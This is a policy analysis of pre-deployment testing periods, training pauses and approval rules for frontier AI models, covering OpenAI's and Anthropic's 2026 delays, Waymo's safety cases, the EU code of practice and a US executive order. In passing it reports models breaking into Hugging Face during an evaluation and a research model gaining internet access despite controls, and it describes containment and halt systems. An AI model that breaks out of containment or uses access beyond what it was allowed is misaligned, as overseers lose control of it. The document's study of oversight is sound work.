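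AI developers can make similar choices during training. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a loop for a model that shows signs of misalignment. The developer looks quickly for an approximate cause, rewinds the later training as far as necessary, and tries again. If the model keeps failing in consistent ways, the developer changes plans and tries to explain why the problem seems intractable.

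Finally, the gate needs a default for unfinished tests. Suppose the assistant has completed 1,800 sessions without a failure when the decision is due. A manager who wants to launch can truthfully say that no test has found a problem. If the default is to wait, the airline either spends another two days running the remaining 1,200 sessions or launches with staff approval.

OpenAI now applies a default of this kind to its most serious monitoring alerts. According to OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that an alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule might have stopped the evaluation that on-call staff allowed to continue in June, weeks before the Hugging Face incident.

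### Waymo's approval process and safety cases

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has to decide whether each new version of its driving software is ready for the road. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favaro and colleagues at Waymo treat this decision as a risk assessment. Reviewers consider the risk of deploying the version that remains after all the engineering and testing. The standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a version can pass with known imperfections if the company can justify accepting them. The paper also discusses who should approve a release, and warns that another company can't simply copy the criteria because they depend on a company's wider safety management and culture.

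Waymo can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, which gives it a fairly clear benchmark. "Unreasonable risk" is much harder to define for a general-purpose model, because its use has no unit equivalent to a mile.

OpenAI wants to build towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls them an aspiration because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve. For the airline, a safety case might claim that the assistant pays the wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. The 3,000 clean sessions support this claim only if they resemble real ones and the automatic grader detects wrong payments. Writing the argument down lets reviewers challenge both assumptions, which they could more easily miss in a list of passed tests.

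### What evidence each gate needs

Before release, testers can examine the version that customers will use. Before internal use, they can examine a checkpoint, but they also need to know whether the company's monitoring and access controls would contain it. Before training, there is no finished model to test, so the evidence must come from earlier models, smaller training runs and forecasts. METR therefore calls for better forecasting of a model's abilities before training.

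In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This is sensible, but a small run may not reveal an ability that appears suddenly in a large one, so the developer needs to keep testing after the larger run begins.

### Waiting periods for internal use

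A condition-based gate holds a model back until the evidence is good enough, while a waiting period ends on a fixed date. The gate gives a developer a reason to finish its tests quickly, or to declare them finished too early. Neither would shorten a fixed waiting period, but that period can end before the tests do, and it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a detailed version for checkpoints. The developer files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. It then has to wait at least X calendar days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A legislature would set X at ten days to begin with and might gradually raise it to 90, since some problems, such as those involving memory or groups of agents, take longer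 to appear.

The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt. A developer that wrongly says a model isn't covered faces a penalty, which the proposal doesn't specify. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body then confirms or revokes the exception.

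Developers can keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next checkpoint's training as well, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A block on training could also create an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate during the delay and produce a larger jump when training resumes.

Other proposals differ in how long the delay lasts and what it blocks. The last column shows how far ahead a developer's newest model would be of the one its staff have just been allowed to use. It assumes the previous section's illustrative growth rate of tenfold a year and that the delay doesn't slow development.

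| Proposal | Minimum wait | What it delays | Newest model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | 1.07 to 1.76 times |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Using a new model to improve later ones | 1.09 times |
| Amodei's proposal | Perhaps 60–90 days | Using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one | 1.46 to 1.76 times |
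| AI Futures Project's idea | 9 months after training | Any use in AI research and development | 5.6 times |
| Brinton's proposal | Until public release | Internal research and development | Varies |

Anthropic's trial is much narrower than annawang's proposal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a far shorter version of the wait that Amodei wants lawmakers to adopt. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it applies to using a new model to improve future ones. An employee could presumably use the model for other work, such as drafting contracts, on day one. This kind of wait wouldn't prevent the model from deleting files or leaking data during that work.

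For the trial, Anthropic must also decide what counts as improving a later model. Writing training code clearly counts, but it is less clear whether fixing a fault in software shared by the training and customer-service teams does. annawang's rule avoids most disputes over what counts by banning everything except safety testing.

That exception is also a weakness, because some of the worst incidents have happened during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a longer wait before ordinary internal use would not have stopped them. So the test environment has to be secure from the first day of the wait.

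The rule could also discourage some repairs. Suppose testers find a fault on day 9 of a ten-day wait, and the developer spends two days training the model to avoid it. The new weights have a new hash, so the rule, read literally, would make the repaired model wait another ten days, until day 21. The developer could instead add a filter around the old model, which leaves the weights unchanged and lets staff use it the next day. A filter is sometimes the better repair, but the developer shouldn't choose it to avoid a second wait. An auditor could allow a shorter wait for a small repair if the developer repeated the affected tests.

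### How much a wait slows development

Amodei wants a waiting period partly to limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, test this idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because each new generation of models must wait. It is still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing, because researchers keep working with their best approved model, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting.

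These figures depend on an uncertain model of research that nobody has fully automated yet, but the mechanism is plausible. If a company submits a new checkpoint every week, its staff can also receive one every week after the first wait, although each arrives late.

The same calculation makes waiting periods look better as protection for testing. A 14-day wait is longer than many external evaluators have had with recent models, and it may slow the company's research only slightly. It would also leave enough time for the airline's 12-day cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, which a ten-day wait would not. A good rule could allow internal use only after 14 days have passed and the model has met its pass conditions.

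Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* suggests letting companies use only publicly released models for research, instead of setting a fixed number of days. Brinton argues that the gap between internal and public models reduces transparency and intensifies the AI race. The rule would be easy for outsiders to understand, but it would encourage companies to release models as soon as possible, because they couldn't use them internally until then. This seems like the wrong incentive for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

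AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Delaying internal use affects that timing only indirectly. To control it directly, a government or company has to delay training.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The table's entries for OpenAI's August and September pauses come from the company's own accounts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Anthropic entries rely on passages from Amodei's November essay that appear in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

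| Decision | Trigger | Length | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident; evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller training runs and customer products |
| OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Same | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
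| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | The pause did not cover less capable models |
| OpenAI cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra release | Safety concerns | Permanent | Development of the Astra line; GPT-6.2 Astra followed |
| Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were below standard | Until they improve | Existing models stayed available |
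| Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model | Need for more testing, monitoring and controls | No fixed length given | Limited internal use |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, November to January | Existing models stayed available |

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the "critical" threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it might have run a dangerous model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

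Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the training pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. The two weeks covered only one kind of training. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or use internet tools. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code and reviewed the other workloads one by one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many Astra and cyber-related workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to new, more secure environments.

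The September pause suggests that two weeks had not been enough. OpenAI had described new internet controls in August, yet a research model gained limited internet access about a month later. After the second pause, OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training and had its strongest models continually test the containment. It also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These controls supplement OpenAI's reviews before staff use and public release.

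The Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release in late September, during the second pause. Cancelling a release is unusual because a company has already paid for most of the training by then. Cancellation doesn't remove the risk of theft or internal misuse unless the company locks away or deletes the model.

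### Anthropic's changing commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, quotes the commitment that replaced this promise. In the post's hypothetical safety crisis, Anthropic has a two-month lead and must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead.

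The second condition does not depend on whether the model is safe, so a company with a two-month lead could reach the end of its required delay with the problem unsolved. The new policy may better reflect what a company would do under competition, but it gives outsiders much less assurance than the old one.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of November, Anthropic had made the three decisions in the table. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause on general releases, while *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported the later start of pretraining. The two delays have different causes, and ending one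 doesn't automatically end the other.

Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. According to Nolan, the company has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These expensive moves make the delay more convincing. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later training anyway. To rule this out, an outsider would have to compare the company's earlier training plans with how it used its computing power during the delay.

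Moving the experts also matters because time alone doesn't improve security. If the same people had spent six weeks preparing a larger training run, Anthropic would have reached January with much the same safeguards and a more capable model to protect.

### The costs of waiting

The airline can estimate the cost of a delay fairly easily. In the earlier example, it loses $50,000 in savings for each extra week of testing. Delays can also hurt customers. Suppose human staff pay the wrong amount in 1 in 100 cases, and tests show that the assistant's error rate is probably below 1 in 600. With 20,000 cases a year, staff would make almost four mistakes a week and the assistant fewer than one. If those were the only errors that mattered, waiting for proof that the assistant's rate is below 1 in 1,000 would mean about three extra mistakes a week.

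This is a good argument for comparing a system with whatever it replaces, but it doesn't justify skipping the fraud tests, because a fraudster can exploit the same weakness repeatedly and do far more damage than scattered human mistakes. The airline might reasonably relax its condition for small payments but keep the one for refunds to a stranger's card.

A pause can also block useful repairs. In *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk description, Netflix engineers point out that when a company freezes all software changes after a failure, security patches and bug fixes have to wait too. When the freeze ends, the backlog of changes goes live all at once. An AI developer can reduce these problems by exempting safety repairs from the pause, as OpenAI partly did, and releasing the other changes gradually afterwards.

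Nobody outside the largest AI companies knows how much revenue these delays have cost them. The LessWrong scenario includes a guess that a pause might cost Anthropic $2 billion a day in market value. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the real announcement. Other news may have influenced the price, and a six-week delay with current products still on sale is much less serious than an indefinite pause after a safety failure. Still, the rise shows that announcing a delay doesn't necessarily frighten investors.

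OpenAI says its new security standards have incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Unlike the delay from a pause, this extra computing doesn't end when training restarts.

### Rivals that continue

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial concession because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also argues that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. But Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

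A comment on StanislavKrym's post gives a simple version of the argument against one company stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if any other company does. If the careful company stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and is equally likely to finish first or be beaten, the chance is the average of the two, 70%, so on these numbers it should continue.

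The comparison assumes that the careful company's participation doesn't make its rivals hurry. If its participation lowers both probabilities by 15 percentage points, to 65% and 45%, continuing gives an average of 55%, and stopping becomes the better choice. The comparison also assumes that the company is right to think it is the careful one. Every company in the race could make the same calculation and decide to keep going.

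Amodei answers that one company's example can influence the others. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in adopting it. This could work for embedded evaluators or waiting periods, which require relatively small sacrifices. It seems less likely to make a rival give up a chance to take the lead. Johnson reports that Amodei therefore also favours legislation that would pause training when safeguards fall behind. Amodei prefers this to limiting computing power for AI research, because a company could end its pause sooner by making its technology safer.

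Competition also affects the people who decide whether a test has passed. In the fictional LessWrong scenario, Anthropic's researchers find that the model fails two important safety checks. Under enormous pressure, the company probably tries the easiest repairs before stopping its training runs. Real condition-based gates have the same difficulty, because a failed test creates urgent pressure to find a repair that passes that test. To check that the repair does more than pass that test, the developer should withhold some tests from the people making the repair and use them only at the gate.

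### Staged release

A company can often release a system in stages instead of choosing between a full launch and a long delay. It can give the system to a few trusted partners, then a small share of customers, then everyone. The early stages expose fewer people to any fault that testing missed, and the company can still withhold the system from later groups.

Releasing the assistant to a small share of customers first would give the airline time to improve it at much less risk to customers. Suppose the assistant really pays the wrong amount in 1 in 600 sessions. A full launch would bring about 1,670 sessions in the first month, with nearly three wrong payments on average. A launch to only 5% of customers would bring about 83 sessions in that month, with 0.14 wrong payments on average.

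A small launch also produces less evidence. If the first month's 83 sessions pass without a failure, the airline can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 28. At that pace, it would need three years to complete 3,000 real sessions. Staged release is better at revealing common problems that the testers didn't think of. If the assistant mishandles 1 in 20 real customers because their names don't match their bookings, the airline has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one case in the first month. It still has to run its large test for rare failures.

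A staged release of a model with strong hacking abilities can also give other people time to prepare. Partners that maintain important software can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals get access to anything similar. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview this way. The benefit depends on how quickly the partners repair what they find, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses is dangerous if it leaks.

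Some harms are irreversible even at the first stage. The airline may never recover a refund paid to a fraudster. A single user can obtain private data or an explanation of a dangerous laboratory technique from a model, and will still have that information after the model is withdrawn. The developer can't withdraw stolen weights either. Developers therefore have to test for these harms before any outsider, and sometimes before any employee, can use the model.

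AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. When the post appeared, Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for more than four months. If a company uses a withheld model to build its successor, the delay may protect the public from misuse of the first model while the company moves closer to a more dangerous one. Before delaying a release, whoever makes the decision should therefore ask how the company's staff will use the model during the delay.

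## How much testing time do laws and standards ask for?

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't set a minimum number of days for testing a model before release. The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose not to sign, comes closest by giving 20 business days as an example. The US government wants companies to voluntarily give it up to 30 days of early access to some models. In June 2026, though, it came close to requiring its approval for releases when it restricted Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

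### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | AI Act's rule for high-risk systems | Law, but not yet in application |
| Allow a minimum time | EU code's 20 business days | Voluntary |
| Allow a minimum time | annawang's 10 to 90 days before internal use | Proposed |
| Give the government early access | US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary |
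| Wait for approval | US government's handling of GPT-5.6 | Formally a request |

A rule that only requires testing doesn't guarantee much testing time, because a developer could comply with an afternoon's work. Requiring developers to give a government agency a month of access doesn't guarantee it either, because the agency could be too short of staff to run any tests.

### The EU's 20 business days

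The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. The code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The safety chapter applies to models and not to products built on them, so the airline can ignore it when planning its refund assistant.

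In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree to give testers "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. The appropriate amount of time depends on the risk and the method, including how new the method is. The text gives a number only as an example: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

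Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement to provide at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which slightly overstates it. A developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time, or an evaluator that a new one needs more. Still, a company that routinely allows five days would struggle to justify treating most of its evaluations as exceptions.

The 20 days also have to cover preparation and analysis. If an evaluator spends eight days adapting and debugging its tools and four analysing results, eight remain for running the tests. That would be enough for the airline's five-day test but probably not for a fix and a full retest as well.

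The same standard applies to a developer's own testers and to external evaluators. But a signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer must know the older model well and foresee no materially different way for the new one to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
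- The developer can't find qualified evaluators, despite an early search and prompt notice to those it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the first exception, because companies release flagships to beat the old scores. The second exception could apply more often, because skilled evaluators are scarce. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that started testing only after such a call closed would need 40 business days in total, or eight weeks, even if it signed a contract the day the call ended. It therefore has to start looking for evaluators well before the release candidate exists.

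The 20-day example also doesn't cover the lighter tests that signatories run while developing a model. For the full assessment before release, a developer can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

In practice, among evaluations since the start of 2025 with published dates for both first access and release, only METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had 20 business days of access.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

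The AI Act has a separate testing rule for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to recruit staff or score credit applications. An AI system that sorted the airline's job applications would probably be high-risk, but its refund assistant probably wouldn't be.

Article 9 of the Act requires testing at appropriate points during development and, in all cases, before a system is placed on the market or put into service. It doesn't specify a number of days. Developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The airline similarly wrote its pass conditions in advance, in week 2.

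The rule will be binding, but the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 EU amendment, postponed it. It will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have also written their own standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published version 1, last updated on 4 December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits the standard to Conrad Stosz and colleagues. METR, which contributed to it, describes it in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) as covering independence, access and transparency. The standard is voluntary, so companies have to follow it only if they have agreed to, for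 instance in a contract with an evaluator.

Those conditions affect how much an evaluator can learn in a given time. Twenty days are much less useful if the company limits the evaluator to ten sessions at once or can stop it from publishing its findings. The forum has since endorsed assessments by evaluators who work inside a company, and Charnock and colleagues report that it has outlined minimum conditions for those too.

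### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publication requirements.

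Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

None of the three laws specifies how long testing should last. A California developer could test for two days and comply by reporting what it did and what it found. The Illinois audit puts some pressure on companies to keep their own promises, including any about testing time. But because the audit is annual, customers could use a model for months before an auditor checks whether the company skipped a promised test.

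Publication could still lengthen testing indirectly, because journalists and rivals can see when a report is thin. Publication would work better if companies had to state the dates each evaluator gained and lost access.

### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

Before the order, American companies gave the government some early access to their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had agreements to evaluate models before and after release.

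*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's Executive Order 14409, added a more formal process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Government agencies develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to the model for "up to 30 days" before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

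The order's 30 calendar days are a maximum, while the EU's 20 business days, which normally take 28 calendar days, are a minimum. A developer that gives the government three days of access has still provided access for "up to 30 days". The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Because the benchmarks test only hacking, the process may never cover a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology.

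An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days. President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) calls the final figure a compromise. Nobody seems to have published a calculation showing that testers need 14, 30 or 90 days.

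The order has no penalty for staying out. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. They advise developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

### How the government has carried out the order

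The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen them.

People with knowledge of White House meetings about the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either term (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. Several parts of the administration will take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

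During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access to it. If the limit applies to the developer's own employees, the review would also delay internal use, which the order doesn't mention.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall them after release.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AISI could lose some of its early access to American models. A company that hasn't seen the framework also can't reliably plan a project around it. The company can reserve 30 days, but it can't know whether its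 model is covered or what will happen if it repairs the model on day 25.

### The government's request about GPT-5.6

The government had intervened in two releases before the framework existed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred people who weren't US citizens from using it and Claude Mythos, the version without the same safeguards. *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were citizens. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak that let people use Fable 5 to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, but worked with the government on a system to block such attempts and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

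*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had discussed the planned launch of GPT-5.6 with OpenAI. The government asked the company to start with a short list of trusted partners. Sam Altman told staff that it would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

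OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. According to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards, and it objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. The Center criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument. BGR also quotes a former legal adviser to Vice President Vance who mentions fears that the voluntary system will become mandatory.

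The episode is weaker evidence about testing, because the 12 days are how long OpenAI waited for permission, not how long anyone tested GPT-5.6. Without published pass conditions, outsiders can't tell whether officials found the model safe enough or became comfortable with the list of customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a more consistent process.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

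Anthropic's Amodei wants lawmakers to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before certain internal uses of a new model, and annawang suggests 10 days at first. Both periods would start much earlier than the executive order's. The company could proceed once the period ended, so stopping a model that failed a test on the last day would require another rule.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The Center describes two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. The Center's proposal doesn't specify a number of days.

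Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies have evaluators work inside them continuously, which would make the specified amount of testing time less important. Evaluators would take serious concerns first to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would also take particularly serious concerns to a government agency if the company failed to address them. The arrangement would be voluntary, so a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could end it.

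| Proposal | What would hold a model back | What would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A fixed wait | The end of the wait |
| annawang's waiting period | A fixed wait | The end of the wait, or an emergency exception |
| Center for American Progress | A temporary government restriction | The end of the restriction, a court or possibly Congress |
| Charnock and colleagues | The company's response to evaluators' concerns | The company's decision |

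### If the review isn't finished in time

Any law that requires a review needs a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished on time. Some existing laws let the activity go ahead, and others block it. US merger law generally lets two companies merge when a 30-day waiting period ends, unless the authorities ask for more information or go to court. A drug company can't sell a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date.

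Suppose a government evaluator needs 200 person-days to review a model. Ten staff would finish in 20 business days. If five of them left before the review began, the remaining five would complete only half of it in that time.

If the law lets the developer release the model on day 20, the public gets a half-tested model. The evaluator might have completed 1,500 clean sessions instead of 3,000, which weakens the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Worse, the evaluator might instead have finished its cyber tests and never started the biological ones.

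If the law blocks the release, the evaluator finishes on day 40 and the developer loses four weeks because the evaluator is short of staff. The delay grows when developers submit models faster than the evaluator can review them. With all ten staff, the evaluator can complete 13 reviews in a year of 260 working days. If developers submit 16 models, three remain at the end of the year, or 12 weeks of work. The queue then keeps growing until the evaluator hires more people or reviews some models less thoroughly.

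| Problem | Unfinished review allows release | Unfinished review blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Half the staff leave | Half the work remains undone at release | Release comes four weeks late |
| 16 models a year, with capacity for 13 | Three reviews' worth of testing never happens | A 12-week queue by the end of the year |
| The developer is slow to provide access | The evaluator loses testing time | The developer delays its own release |
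| The government leaves posts empty | Dangerous models may go untested | Harmless models may stay off the market |

The defaults also create different incentives. A developer that can release on day 20 gains from every day the evaluator spends waiting for a password. The law can reduce this problem by starting the count only when the evaluator has working access to the release candidate. Under a rule that blocks release, officials can hurt a company just by leaving its review unfinished. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts because it worries about this kind of favouritism.

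The current voluntary arrangements mostly allow release even when testing falls short. The executive order gives the government no power to stop a launch on the grounds that 30 days was too short. The EU code lets a developer go ahead without external evaluators if it can't find any, provided it takes the uncertainty into account. GPT-5.6 is the exception, since OpenAI waited for officials to clear the broad launch.

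A law could also make the default for unfinished tests depend on the harm being tested for. If a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is unfinished, the default could be to block release, because nobody can take back what a user has learned. For faults that a company can quickly correct, the default could be a limited release with extra monitoring. In either case, the evaluator could have one extension if it explains publicly what remains to be done. This would reduce developers' certainty about timing, but less than an open-ended wait would.

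### Should the law set a number of days?

A testing period set in days, such as 20 business days, is easy to check because an outsider needs only the start and end dates, whereas people can disagree about whether an evaluator had "adequate" time. A company can also put the number in its project plan at the start, so that if development runs late, the manager can't make up the delay by shortening the evaluation.

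A legal minimum would also reduce the competitive pressure to shorten testing. A company that voluntarily gives evaluators a month may lose customers to a rival that gives them a week. If the law requires both to give a month, neither gains by giving less. A voluntary code doesn't bind companies that don't sign it.

Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations could strengthen public trust, though they may also delay releases.

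A single number of days will also be wrong for many tests. The airline's 3,000 two-hour sessions take five days with 50 running at once and 25 days with ten, so either way they fit within 28 calendar days. If each session lasts ten hours and only ten can run at once, they take 125 days. Twenty-eight days would be far too long for a quick test of a minor update, and the wait could keep customers on a version with a known security fault.

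A minimum also risks becoming the normal amount. If an evaluator asks for 35 days, the company may answer that the law requires only 20. The EU code partly avoids this because it calls for as much time as each method needs and gives 20 business days only as an example. But that flexibility makes it easier for a company to allow less.

A minimum still seems worthwhile for major releases, since so many evaluators have had much less than 20 business days. It should exempt small changes and urgent repairs, and it should specify access as well as time. Without a rule on access, a developer could replace the release candidate on day 15, leaving the evaluator only five days with the version that people will use.
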